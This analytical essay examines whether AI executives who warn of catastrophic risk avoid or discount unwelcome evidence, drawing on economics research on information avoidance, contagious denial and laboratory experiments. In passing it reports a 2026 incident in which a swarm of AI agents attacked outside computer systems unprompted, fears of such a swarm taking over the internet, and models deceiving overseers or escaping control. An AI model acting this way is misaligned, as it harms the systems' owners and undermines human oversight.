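# Information avoidance by decision makers who acknowledge catastrophic AI risk

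## What the charge is and how it could be tested

Information avoidance is the choice not to learn something that one could learn. Economists and psychologists have mostly studied it in ordinary settings, such as a patient who skips a medical test or an investor who stops checking an account when the market falls. Heads of AI companies, investors and officials have said publicly that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and many of them have continued to build it, fund it or let others build it. One suspicion is that some of them would rather not find out how large the danger is. This is a hypothesis about how they treat evidence. Their decision to continue cannot confirm it, because a person may warn of a danger and carry on for several other reasons.

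### The acknowledgements of 2023 and 2026

In what follows, an acknowledgement is a public statement by a decision maker that AI could cause catastrophic harm. The best known is a single sentence published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Its signatories agreed that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside other threats to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), they included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who all ran frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models. Executives from Microsoft and Google also signed, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of the field, but Meta's leaders did not. The Center for AI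 Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* also lists Ted Lieu, a member of the US Congress, as a signatory.

The sentence gives no probability or date and does not specify what its signatories should do. The statements of September 2026 were much more specific. That month Jacob Coxon, who had worked as a researcher at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused the two companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (the work of making AI systems do what people intend), publicly agreed that many of his colleagues think AI could kill everyone. He put the chance of that within a decade at more than 10%, as Oreskovic reported in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (2026).

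A few days later, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei called on companies to improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI, and over the summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, common standards and speed limits across the democratic countries' AI industry, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators, but it could not take the other two steps alone.

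In an interview the same week, Altman accepted that AI could escape human control, according to *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* (Umoh, 2026). He too looked to joint action. Asked why the heads of the leading companies did not meet and make a plan, he said he thought they would, and that neither egos nor profit could be allowed to get in the way, Oreskovic reported. By 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman were asking for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In the same post they called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

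Many outsiders find that combination baffling. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, writes that anyone who takes these people at their word will naturally wonder whether they belong to a death cult. Umoh argues more soberly that a warning has to lead, at some stage, to a decision about what the company will do differently.

### What counts as avoiding information

People often fail to collect useful information, usually for ordinary reasons. *Information Avoidance* (Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2017), a review of research in economics and psychology, therefore counts such a failure as avoidance only if the person knows the information is available and either has free access to it or would turn it down even if access were free.

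The awareness condition requires a person to know that a particular piece of information exists, but not to know its content. A university teacher who knows that students have filled in their ratings meets the condition even without knowing whether the ratings are good. An executive who signed the 2023 statement knows that AI may be dangerous, but may not know that a certain test result on a certain model exists. Without that knowledge, the executive cannot be said to avoid the result.

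The condition about cost is the hard one to apply, because getting nearly all information takes money or at least time. Someone who forgoes an expensive medical test may dislike the price or dread the result, and an observer cannot tell which. Golman and colleagues add that people can use the price as an excuse, to themselves as well as to others. The case is clear when the information is free and having it would not affect anything else, such as insurance rates (their example), or when a person pays to stay ignorant. For a company, a safety test takes engineers' time and delays release. It may also create legal liability for whatever it finds, a side effect much like a change in insurance rates.

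Golman and colleagues describe four ways to avoid a conclusion: physical avoidance, inattention, biased interpretation and forgetting. The teacher can leave the ratings unopened, or open them and then keep her mind on something else. She can read them closely and decide that only the lazy students complained, or she can let the unkind comments fade until, by the next term, she remembers the friendly ones. Golman and colleagues also describe a more specialised tactic, self-handicapping, in which people arrange to do a task badly so that they learn nothing about their ability from the result, as when a teacher never prepares and can then blame bad ratings on her lack of preparation.

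The review groups all of this under information avoidance, but separating the cases is useful because a person who refuses to read a report leaves different evidence from one who reads it and ignores it. Here the term means declining information that one knows is available and would decline even if it were free. When this serves as an excuse for an act that harms others, it is willful ignorance. The review's everyday example is a prosperous person who stays out of poor neighbourhoods, where seeing how people live might make it hard not to give.

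Motivated discounting means giving bad news less weight than the evidence warrants because one wants it to be false. Suppose an executive puts the chance that a model is dangerous at 5%, and a test then gives a result four times as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one. The odds go from 5:95 to 20:95, so the executive's estimate should rise to about 17%. An executive who moves only to 7% has underreacted, but some people underreact to all news, so this alone does not show a motive. A weaker reaction to bad news than to good news of equal strength would suggest one, as would different reactions among people who have the same evidence but different wishes.

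Golman and colleagues describe an experiment that isolates the wish rather well. Researchers gave negotiators the file of a legal case, told them which side they would represent, and paid them for correctly predicting the judge's ruling. Negotiators who learned their side before reading the file made far more biased predictions than those who learned it afterwards, and more often failed to settle. In another study, people stated what they would pay for a gamble on drawing a red ball from an urn of 100, knowing only the minimum and maximum number of red balls. Raising the minimum increased their offers, but lowering the maximum did not change them. Intelligence may be no protection. The review cites work in which people with the most scientific knowledge were the most polarised about climate change.

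Finally, normalcy bias is the tendency to read a warning of disaster as a sign of ordinary conditions, as when an office worker hears the fire alarm and assumes it is a drill. Unlike motivated discounting, it doesn't require wanting the warning to be false, so someone with nothing at stake can make the same mistake.

### Other reasons to warn and carry on

The simplest alternative explanation is that the speaker has looked at the evidence and honestly judges the risk to be low, or worth taking. Altman has said roughly this. In *Can superintelligence ever be controlled?* (Shontell, 2026), he calls a 10% risk of AI killing everyone by the end of the decade unacceptable and insists that OpenAI has not taken such a risk and would not. Amodei gives a more detailed version in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he argues that the risk depends on how people build the technology and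 is not fixed like the odds of a dice throw. He says the right choices can make it very small, and a careful company can lower the total risk by setting an example that others have to match.

*Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (Shontell, 2026), an earlier article by the same interviewer, gives Amodei's estimate of the chance of doom as 10% to 25% and Elon Musk's as 10% to 20%. Someone could consistently hold such an estimate for the world as a whole and believe that their own company lowers the risk, though that belief may be wrong. Amodei also says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That promise means something only if the company looks for evidence that AI can't be built safely.

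Another account is based on competition. If one careful company stops, less careful ones will continue and build the same technology. The blogger Scott Alexander defends a form of this argument in *Against SURA* (2026), where SURA stands for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". He would prefer a global pause. Failing that, he wants safety-minded companies to get as far ahead as possible, then stop together and use their lead, perhaps six months or only two, to make the most advanced systems safe before the others catch up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, replies that anyone who keeps building something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason. Vitalik objects that in practice the plan is the same as the openly domineering one, in which the good people hurry to build the technology first.

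Whoever is right about the ethics, the race argument explains why a company would not stop, but hardly why it would not look for evidence of danger. Alexander's plan requires a good deal of looking, since a company that means to halt at the last safe moment has to know when that moment has come. A racing company may, however, skip a slow test that it would gladly have run if it took no time, and that fails the condition about cost. A leader may also prefer ignorance for strategic reasons. Golman and colleagues give the example of a union leader who does not ask the members whether they would take management's first offer, because not knowing helps him hold out for more. An executive who expects a bad finding to bring pressure to stop could reason in the same way, and would then be both racing and avoiding information.

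Secrecy looks much like ignorance from outside. A company that says nothing about a hazard may have studied it at length, and silence about an evaluation is equally compatible with a full internal report and with no report at all. Altman gave a harmless example in his interview when he would not "pre-announce private discussions" with his competitors, Oreskovic reported, which shows that he had information and withheld it. He has also argued that companies should be more open about serious accidents, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026).

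Limited attention is another possible explanation, since the head of a large company cannot read everything. Golman and colleagues do not count inattention as information avoidance when it only saves effort, because reading even a free document takes time that could go to other work. They do count it when it follows the reader's feelings, as when someone spends an hour on a pleasant report and only glances at an unpleasant one.

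### The marketing charge

The remaining explanation is that the warnings are a form of advertising or lobbying. If so, the speakers may carry on because they never believed the danger was serious. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares AI companies with the cigarette makers who met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and decided to ask for more research. He argues that the AI industry instead emphasizes enormous future harms so that present ones, such as discrimination and deepfakes, look small. He notes that Musk and other executives called for a moratorium in March 2023 but none of them kept to it. He adds that the president of the European Commission adopted the language of extinction in September 2023, praised the American companies' voluntary rules at almost the same time, and later pushed to weaken the EU's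 AI Act.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) makes a more modest complaint. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. The company was also preparing to list its shares and describing a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf asks whether such an industry should regulate itself, a question that applies even if Amodei is sincere.

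Alexander answers the marketing charge in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He distinguishes three versions: the warnings advertise the power of the product, or they distract from nearer harms, or they invite regulation that only large companies could survive. All are false, he says, for reasons that apply to each:

- Experts outside the companies are as worried as those inside. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, over half of whom saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. Hinton left Google to warn people. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a non-disparagement clause, although the refusal could have cost him $2 million in shares.
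- The leaders held these views before they had anything to sell. Amodei was debating the danger of superintelligence in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and before he worked in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he was already talking of an arms race and of getting companies to cooperate.
- As corporate plots, the schemes would be very stupid ones.

The dates are strong evidence against the idea that Amodei made up his fears to sell a product. They are weaker evidence against the explanation Kayser-Bril thinks more likely, that executives saw how well the story worked and pushed it, because executives could have done that while sincerely believing the story. The people who gave up money are mostly people who left, so their sacrifices are little evidence of the motives of those who stayed. The broken moratorium is also poor evidence for the charge, since a company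 with sincere fears would have ignored it too if it was caught in a race. Amodei also says he thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when the models were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones.

### Telling the explanations apart

Suppose an outside evaluator finishes a short report on whether a new model deceives the people who oversee it, and sends it to the head of the company. Months later the company is still training larger models. Every explanation so far is consistent with that. To tell them apart, we would need to know what happened to the report, and what would have happened if it had taken less time to read or contained better news.

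| Explanation | What one should find if it is true |
|---|---|
| Information avoidance | The executive knew of the report and left it unread though it was free, or spent money or effort so as not to receive it. |
| Motivated discounting | The executive read it and found fault with it, while accepting equally weak evidence that the model was safe. People with no stake in the answer gave it more weight. |
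| Normalcy bias | The executive read it as a routine matter, and so did people with no stake in the answer. |
| Honest judgement | The executive sought the report out, can say what finding would change the plan, and changes the plan when that finding arrives. |
| A race | The executive read it and believed it, kept going, and would slow down if rivals had to do the same. |
| Secrecy | Internal papers show that the company studied the problem thoroughly and that outsiders heard little of it. |
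| Limited attention | Good news went unread as often as bad. A one-page summary, or an hour set aside for it, cured the neglect. |
| Marketing | In private the executive thought the danger slight. The public warnings followed sales, share offerings or pending laws, and stopped where they began to cost money. |

Some of these tests are much easier to run than others. Public conduct can already provide evidence against the marketing account, for instance when a company accepts a real setback. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks. Distinguishing secrecy from avoidance requires internal records or sworn testimony. The hardest test is finding out what someone would have done if the information had been free. Outsiders can seldom observe this in a company, though an experimenter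 can easily set up such a choice.

More than one explanation can be true at once, and different explanations can apply to different people in the same company. A safety team may write a frank report, a manager may shorten it, and the chief executive may read only the summary. The person with the power to act would then lack information that the company had. Whether anyone avoided that information depends on whether the chief executive knew there was more to read and on why the manager shortened the report.

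## Why a person might prefer not to know

In the usual economic theory of decisions, nobody acting alone has a reason to turn down free information. Eichberger and Pasichnichenko (2025) explain that the value of such information cannot be negative because a person can ignore it if it doesn't help. Suppose a woman has a 10% chance of an outcome worth 0 and a 90% chance of one worth 100, and a free test would tell her which she will get. If she can't change the outcome, she expects 90 with or without the test. If knowing would let her raise the bad outcome from 0 to 4, she expects 90.4 with the test, so she should take it.

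This argument assumes that nobody else reacts to what she knows. That assumption fails for the union leader who avoids asking his members about an offer, and his ignorance helps him. The argument also assumes that she cares only about how things turn out, not about how she feels while she waits.

### Dread, and how much knowing helps

Anticipatory utility is the pleasure or dread a person feels now from thinking about the future. Suppose the woman cares only about this feeling, and that it equals the square root of the outcome she expects. A square root rises steeply at first and then flattens, so learning that she will get 0 hurts her much more than learning that she will get 100 pleases her. Without the test, she expects 90 and feels 9.49. With it, she has a 90% chance of feeling 10 and a 10% chance of feeling 2, because knowing lets her raise the bad outcome from 0 to 4. That averages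 9.20, so she refuses a free test that would improve her prospects. She would take it only if knowing let her raise the bad outcome above about 24.

The example suggests that people avoid news they can do little about. The economist Botond Kőszegi similarly concluded that patients should not avoid news of a perfectly treatable condition, but may avoid a diagnosis that threatens something worse. In a study by Yaniv, Benador and Sagi that Golman and colleagues cite, 33% to 47% of people wanted a genetic test when no treatment existed, compared with 80% to 93% when one did.

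The race between AI companies matters here because a leader who expects rivals to build the technology anyway may feel that knowing would let her improve the bad outcome only from 0 to 4. If dread motivates her, she is likely to test eagerly for faults her engineers can fix and to avoid research on whether anyone can control such systems at all.

The theory predicts far more avoidance than researchers find. It implies that a person with feelings like these should refuse all useless information, but in one experiment that Golman and colleagues describe, people paid to learn a fact that could not affect their decision. Golman, Loewenstein and colleagues (2021), in *The Demand for, and Avoidance of, Information*, attribute some of the demand for information to curiosity, which can outweigh the wish to ignore bad news.

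The economists Kfir Eliaz and Ran Spiegler raised the other difficulty. If nothing can be done, the woman in the example refuses the test whether the chance of a bad result is 1% or 99%. If something can be done, she becomes more willing to take it as the danger grows. At a 50% chance of the bad outcome, she takes the test if she can raise that outcome above about 17. Real people often do the reverse. Golman and colleagues note that women whose breast cancer symptoms are getting worse wait longer to see a doctor than women whose symptoms are steady. One possible reason is that a diagnosis is harder to stop thinking about than a suspicion, so confirming bad news hurts even someone who already expected it.

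### Hopeful beliefs

A person can also protect her mood by believing that things will go well. Brunnermeier and Parker (2005), in *Optimal Expectations*, ask which beliefs would make someone happiest on average over her life, counting both the hope she enjoys beforehand and the results she eventually gets. These beliefs are typically a little more optimistic than the evidence supports. For an investor deciding how much to put into a risky venture, small errors near the best amount do little harm. Halving her error reduces the harm to about a quarter, but reduces the extra hope only by about half, so a little optimism leaves her happier overall. The bias should be smaller where a wrong belief would do more damage.

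Brunnermeier and Parker treat this process as subconscious. Their investor sincerely believes her forecast and cannot work out the true odds from it. If someone offers her evidence that would undermine the forecast, she has a motive to decline it, but she is avoiding information only if she does. Golman and colleagues use this idea to explain why many people at risk of Huntington's disease, an inherited and fatal brain disorder, do not get tested.

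It is hard to say what the theory predicts for the head of an AI company. If she thinks her decisions hardly affect the total risk, optimism has almost no downside for her. But if her company's next model could be the one that escapes control, a mistake would be extremely harmful, and she ought to be more realistic than most people.

### Ignorance as an excuse

A person may also avoid information to avoid guilt. *Self-Image and Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and van der Weele, 2017) models a person who wants to think well of herself and can find out how much others would gain from an action that would require a sacrifice from her. If she learns that they would gain a great deal and still does nothing, she has to conclude that she is selfish. Not finding out lets her go on believing that she would have done the right thing had she known.

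A person who avoids information knows that she chose not to look, but that choice is weaker evidence of selfishness than a selfish choice made with full knowledge, so her opinion of herself suffers less.

Dread and guilt should lead to different behaviour once the decision is over. Someone who dreads a fact should keep avoiding it, while someone protecting her self-image can look, because she made the decision without knowing it. *Self-image and strategic ignorance in moral dilemmas*, an earlier working paper, reports two experiments in which many people looked at the consequences for others only after deciding, and some paid to remain ignorant. An executive who put off reading a safety report until the day after a release would fit the same pattern, although she might have delayed only because she was busy.

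People also avoid information so that others cannot blame them. Golman and colleagues give the example of a taxpayer who believes he is entitled to a deduction and doesn't consult an accountant, because the accountant could only talk him out of it. They add that the law often encourages this, because it holds people criminally responsible for negligence only if they knew of a danger to life or safety, or could reasonably be expected to know of it. That last condition limits the protection, since a chief executive who signed the 2023 statement could claim ignorance only of a particular test, not of the danger in general.

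Someone who fears only blame may be willing to hear a warning if nobody can prove she heard it. She might accept one over lunch but ask her staff not to put it in an email. The lack of a written record would then be weak evidence that she didn't know.

An organisation can protect itself from blame by collecting little evidence of its failures, without anyone refusing to read a document. Golman and colleagues describe a US programme to reduce pollution in the Chesapeake Bay that measured its progress with a computer model. In the model the water kept getting cleaner, while samples from the bay showed no discernible change. Little money went to the field measurements that could have confirmed the failure, though a desire to save money could also be part of the explanation.

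### How denial can spread

So far, this section has considered people deciding alone. In *Groupthink*, Bénabou (2013) asks when one person's denial of bad news makes others more likely to deny it too. He models a group working on a joint project, such as the staff of a bank.

All members first see the same news about a project. With probability q the news is good and the project is worth H; otherwise the news is bad and the project is worth L. After bad news, each member chooses between realism (accepting the news) and denial (explaining it away and remembering it as good). Denial may take some effort, m. Each member then decides whether to work, which takes effort c. While waiting for the result, members feel hope or dread depending on what they expect, and s measures how much that feeling matters to them. When the result arrives, a share α of each member's payoff depends on her own work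 and the rest on the average work of the others. The discount factor δ measures how much later payoffs count. Bénabou assumes that a member who accepts the bad news will stop working, while one who knows only the original odds will keep working.

Suppose the news is bad, and that q is 0.9, H is 4, L is −6, c is 1, α is 0.5 and s is 0.8. For simplicity, assume that denial takes no effort (m is 0) and that later payoffs count in full (δ is 1).

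If everyone else accepts the news, they stop working. A member who also accepts it stops too and gets 0. If she denies it, she spends 1 on work and eventually loses 3, her half share of the 6. In the meantime she enjoys hope worth 3.2, which is 0.8 times the 4 she expects. Her total is −0.8, so she is better off accepting it.

If everyone else denies the bad news, they keep working on a bad project. Even if she stops, she will lose 3 from their work and another 2.4 from dreading that loss, for a total of −5.4. If she joins the denial, she gives up 1 now and eventually loses 6, but she also gets some hope, though less than before. She knows that she tends to explain bad news away, so remembering good news only brings her back to the original odds of 90%. At those odds she expects to gain 3, and the hope is worth 2.4. Her total is −4.6, which is better than −5.4.

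| | Everyone else accepts the news | Everyone else denies it |
|---|---|---|
| She accepts it | 0 | −5.4 |
| She denies it | −0.8 | −4.6 |
| Her incentive to deny | −0.8 | +0.8 |

Bénabou's equation 9 gives this incentive in general form:

−m − δ[c − (δ + s)αL] + δsr[(1 − α)λL + H − L]

Here λ is the share of the others who accept the news, and r is the probability a denier assigns to the news having been good. r is 1 for someone who normally accepts bad news, because she would have no reason to distrust her memory, and q for someone who always denies it. The first part of the formula, −m − δ[c − (δ + s)αL], is the loss from working on a bad project, which is 6.4 in both columns of the table. The rest, which begins with δsr, is the gain from hope, which is 5.6 when the others are realists and 7.2 when they are deniers.

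A group of realists therefore has no reason to change, and neither does a group of deniers, even though each denier ends up with −4.6 instead of 0. With these numbers, both outcomes are possible if s is between about 0.67 and 1. Below that range everyone accepts the news, and above it everyone denies it. If a member's payoff depended entirely on her own work and not on the group's, her incentive to deny would be −3.8 and she would accept the news.

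In this model, denial spreads because deniers keep working on a project that does harm, which makes the truth worse for everyone else and gives them more reason to avoid it. Bénabou calls this the "Mutually Assured Delusion" principle. Members do not copy one another. They have all seen the same news, so they learn nothing from one another's behaviour, and the return on one member's work does not depend on whether the others work. The principle works in reverse when the project remains worthwhile after bad news, that is, when L is above 0. If a bank's staff keep making ordinary home loans in a mild recession, their optimism gives a colleague who has seen the figures better prospects than she would have if everyone lost heart, so she finds the figures easier to accept.

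Since everyone in the model has seen the news, their denial is closer to motivated discounting than to information avoidance. Bénabou also analyses a version in which people choose whether to learn the news, and finds that ignorance spreads when it increases the risks to others. For example, suppose the neighbours of the woman with the free test can take one too. If they do and act on the results, her bad outcome is 77 if she stays ignorant and 81 if she knows. Taking the test is then worth 9.90 to her and refusing it 9.88, so she takes it. If the neighbours refuse, her bad outcomes are 0 and 4 again, and she refuses as well.

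People are most sensitive to denial in those who can do them the most harm. A manager who ignores a warning can put her staff out of work, but a clerk in denial who works harder than the facts justify does her little harm. Bénabou shows that when this imbalance is large enough, the manager's response depends only on her own character and situation, and the staff follow her into realism or denial. They can influence her only when both sides are in partial denial. A group in denial may also turn on a member who raises the bad news again, although everyone would have been better off had they agreed in advance to protect that person.

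### Does a race between AI companies fit the model?

According to Bénabou, the ventures most prone to collective denial include those based on new and complex technologies that are usually profitable but carry a small chance of disaster, especially when the people involved cannot easily leave. This description fits frontier AI reasonably well. One company's denial could also seriously harm its rivals, who would suffer along with everyone else if it ignored a warning and lost control of a system.

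Other assumptions fit less well. Everyone in the model sees the same news, whereas AI companies run many of their tests in private. They all heard about the attack by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026, but one company may not know what another's evaluations found. It might take a rival's release of a new AI model as a sign that the tests went well, which could be a bad mistake but would not be wishful thinking. The basic model also assumes that the return on a member's work doesn't depend on what the others do, whereas a company that stops alone in a race may lose its place. Bénabou extends the model to more complicated payoffs, so it may still apply, but the race gives companies an ordinary reason to continue that outsiders could mistake for denial.

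A bigger problem is the assumption that people stop once they accept the bad news. Suppose every AI company would continue anyway because its rivals would. A rival's denial would then not change what the rival did, so it would not make the truth any worse, and denial could not spread between companies as it does in the model. Each company's leaders would still have a motive for denial, and a stronger one, because wishful thinking does little harm when it doesn't change the decision.

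Denial can spread from company to company only if some leaders are willing to slow down when they accept bad news. Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model suggests that such leaders may exist. Calls for joint action are weaker evidence, because a leader who would stop only if everyone else did could fully accept the news and still carry on.

The size of the possible disaster also matters. In the numerical example, a person who knew only the original odds would not start work if L were below about −25, so the model can cover human extinction only if the leaders also expect enormous benefits from success. A worse disaster can end denial. The group can remain in denial if L is −10 but not if it is −12, because each member would then lose too much by working on the project. Bénabou finds that in groups whose members depend more heavily on one another or were more confident at the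 start, worse news can instead frighten realists into denial.

The model fits a single company better. Employees see much of the same evidence, depend on the same leaders' decisions and often own shares in the company. Bénabou points to Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, where employees had on average 58% of their pension portfolios in company stock. Most never sold it, although they could have done so at nearly any time.

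Bénabou's mathematics shows only that contagious denial is possible. His supporting evidence comes mainly from studies of individuals and from the history of corporate failures, although experimenters have since tested the contagion directly in the laboratory. People in a company who seem to be in denial may know the truth and be afraid to tell the boss. What they do with their own money can help show what they believe. Bénabou cites a study of managers who worked in mortgage securitisation, which is packaging home loans for sale to investors, before the financial crisis of 2008. These managers were more likely to buy a house at the peak of the bubble than property lawyers or financial analysts who covered other industries. They apparently believed in the housing market, but not necessarily because they wanted to, since people who were already optimistic about housing may have been more likely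 to take those jobs.

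## Laboratory experiments on declining information

In laboratory experiments, economists have offered people free information to study guilt and dread as reasons for declining it. Recently, they have also used such experiments to test whether avoidance spreads through a group.

### The moral wiggle room game

The standard experiment on guilt comes from *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007). One player chooses between A and B, and her choice determines both her own payment and an anonymous partner's. She always gets $6 from A and $5 from B. Her partner's payment also depends on which of two versions of the game they are playing.

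| | Interests conflict | Interests agree |
|---|---|---|
| A | $6 for her, $1 for the partner | $6 for her, $5 for the partner |
| B | $5 for her, $5 for the partner | $5 for her, $1 for the partner |

Among players who knew that their interests conflicted with their partner's, 74% chose B, giving up $1 so that the partner would get $4 more. Other players knew only that their interests were equally likely to conflict or not, and could click a button to find out. Spiekermann (2013) reports in *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* that 44% of this second group did not click, and that 86% of those who did not click chose A. When interests did conflict, the share choosing B fell to 37% among players who had the button.

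This result counts against the idea that players care only about how the money is divided. Someone who did would always click, because the click is free and the answer might change her choice. Dana and colleagues conclude that many people share mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others. Spiekermann mentions a more charitable reading, which he developed with Weiss, that some players may sincerely think fairness requires less of them when they are unsure of the consequences. An executive might likewise believe that she must act on proven dangers but has no duty to look for them.

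Clicking a button takes a little effort and delays the payment. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also called *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, therefore replaced the button with two folders, one that revealed the partner's payments and one that did not, so that staying ignorant took as much effort as finding out. Even so, 53% chose ignorance. With full information, 78% made the fair choice, compared with 22% without it. Only 27 people made decisions in the experiment.

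*Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra, Leib et al., 2023) pooled 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants in experiments of this kind. It found that 40% of participants avoided easily obtainable information about how their choice would affect someone else. Altruistic behaviour was 15.6 percentage points lower when participants could choose whether to see the information than when the experimenters provided it. Two of the researchers, Linh Vu and Margarita Leib, wrote in Scientific American's *Why Some People Choose Not to Know* that it fell from 55% to 39%.

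Rates of ignorance vary widely around the average, from 16% to 73% in the 14 published studies that Grossman and Hua (2025) compared in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*. Time pressure makes ignorance more common, and small changes in the wording of the question can change the rate substantially. Some experiments, including one in Norway, found that participants did not use ignorance as an excuse.

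### How much of the ignorance is an excuse

Players who don't click for the information may want an excuse to take the $6, or they may not be paying attention. To separate the two explanations, Vu and colleagues compared players who had asked for the information with players who had received it without asking. Those who asked were seven percentage points more likely to share. Vu and Leib argue that if inattention were the only reason players didn't click, those who clicked would have been no more generous than the others.

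The difference is real but small. Suppose 100 people play, 55 of them would share if they knew the consequences, and 40 do not click. If those 40 were a random selection, 33 of the 60 who click would share, or 55%. A gap of seven points raises that number to about 37, only four more than chance would produce. The other 18 or so people who would share if they knew are among those who do not click. If they take the larger payment, they account for most of the fall in altruism.

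The comparison also does not show why people decline the information. A person who will take $6 whatever happens to her partner has no use for the information, so she may skip the button without needing an excuse. Exley and Kessler (2023), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, address this problem with a new control group. They kept the game the same but paid the chooser's share to a third person, so the chooser decided between two strangers and could not gain from ignorance. Anyone who wanted to look fair could click and then choose fairly at no cost to herself.

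Across six studies with 6,421 subjects, between 62% and 73% avoided the information by not clicking when their own money was at stake, and between 41% and 56% did so when it was not. Exley and Kessler attribute the difference of 9 to 21 percentage points, or between 14% and 34% of the avoidance, to people protecting their image. A version in which the chooser received both payments gave almost the same estimate.

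Exley and Kessler attributed a small part of the remaining avoidance to reluctance to choose between two people, or to learn that one is in the less favourable version. The design of the screen mattered far more. In the usual game, a player can choose A or B straight away or ask to see the payments first. When players first had to decide whether to see them, avoidance fell from 65% to 21%. Larson and Capra's players also had to make that decision explicitly and avoided the information far more often, but their sample was tiny.

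Some players who seem too lazy to look may still be using ignorance as an excuse. Grossman and Hua point out that when ignorance is the default, players readily look once it no longer excuses a selfish choice, and Grossman and van der Weele had already found that many people look after they have decided. But excuses probably don't explain most cases, because about half of Exley and Kessler's control group did not look either, although they had nothing to excuse. Willful ignorance therefore does occur in these games, but much less often than the headline figure of 40%. Counting every unread safety report as a deliberate excuse would probably lead to the same overestimate.

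### Paying to avoid a diagnosis

Studying dread requires a different kind of experiment, in which the news concerns the person's own future. In *Fantasy and Dread*, Ganguly and Tasoff (2016) offered to test people for two types of herpes virus. Type 1 typically causes cold sores, and type 2 usually infects the genitals. The subjects were 194 sexually active people aged 18 to 25, according to Claremont Graduate University (2014), where Tasoff worked. The material they were given about both types included photographs of infected genitals, which Connecticut Public (2014) describes as guaranteed to make them not want the disease.

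Anyone who refused a test had to give up $10, so a wish to save money cannot explain the refusals. Fear of the needle cannot explain them either, because the researchers drew the subjects' blood before offering the tests. Only 5% refused the test for type 1, but 16% refused the test for type 2. These refusals meet the strictest standard for information avoidance, since the subjects paid to avoid learning their results.

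The difference between the two tests suggests that people avoid news more when it could be worse. In another part of the study, people could pay to learn early whether they had won a lottery, although they could not use the knowledge. The larger the prize, the more likely they were to pay. People thus seek information out of hope and avoid it out of dread, which would make an AI executive keener to hear about a model's potential benefits than about its dangers. Still, 84% of the subjects accepted even the more frightening test.

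### Waiting for screams

Bénabou's theory of contagious denial predicts that one person's avoidance of information makes others avoid it too. The herpes tests and the wiggle room game cannot show whether this happens. *Heads in the Sand* (Sonderegger, Tufano and Woo, 2025) tested the prediction with 465 people in 17 laboratory sessions at the University of Nottingham. Each session formed one group, with about 27 members on average, and everyone wore headphones.

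A computerised lottery decided whether the group would sit in silence at the end of the hour or listen to a series of distressing human screams. Each member could learn the result at once or wait until just before the screams were due. Looking cost nothing, and it helped everybody, because the volume of the screams depended on how many people had avoided the news:

volume = 50 + 50 × (share of the group that avoided)

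In a group of 30, each person who found out lowered the volume by about 1.7 points for everyone. A person who cared only about the noise should therefore always have chosen to find out. Members decided at the same time and could not talk to each other.

Before group members chose, the researchers told some groups that 20% of an earlier group had avoided the information, and told others that 80% had. Both figures were true of particular groups in a pilot study. The researchers also explained that similar behaviour would produce a volume of about 60 with few avoiders and 90 with many. Members who heard the 80% figure expected 59% of their own group to avoid the information, while those who heard the 20% figure expected 37%.

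Their own avoidance also rose, from 24% to 33%. Sonderegger and colleagues estimate that when a person expects avoidance among others to be 10 percentage points higher, her own chance of avoiding rises by about 5 points. Few avoiders chose carelessly. On a scale from 0 to 10, they rated the strength of their preference at 6.6 on average, and only 6% said they were indifferent.

The average effect is somewhat uncertain. Its p-value is 0.045, so chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in 22. That calculation treats the 465 people as independent, although the researchers assigned the 20% or 80% message to whole sessions. Adding controls for participants' characteristics made the estimate somewhat larger. The experiment needs repeating before anyone relies on the exact size of the effect.

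#### Dread or imitation?

People might avoid information when others do simply because they like to fit in. To test this, Sonderegger and colleagues asked participants how they would feel if they learned that screams were coming, that no screams were coming, or nothing at all. Participants who expected many others to avoid the information thought they would feel worse on learning that screams were coming than other participants did, but the two groups gave about the same answers for learning that no screams were coming.

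That pattern fits Bénabou's explanation, because other people's ignorance makes the screams louder but leaves silence unchanged. If people had wanted to conform, they should have found looking less attractive whatever the result. Expecting others to avoid the news was also associated with avoiding it oneself, but only among people who thought screams were likely.

Participants who heard the 80% figure also became more likely to believe that the lottery would bring screams, though the figure had nothing to do with the odds. This mistake may have caused part of the increase in avoidance. In a similar experiment by Falk and Zimmermann, however, changing people's beliefs about the odds did not significantly change how many avoided the news.

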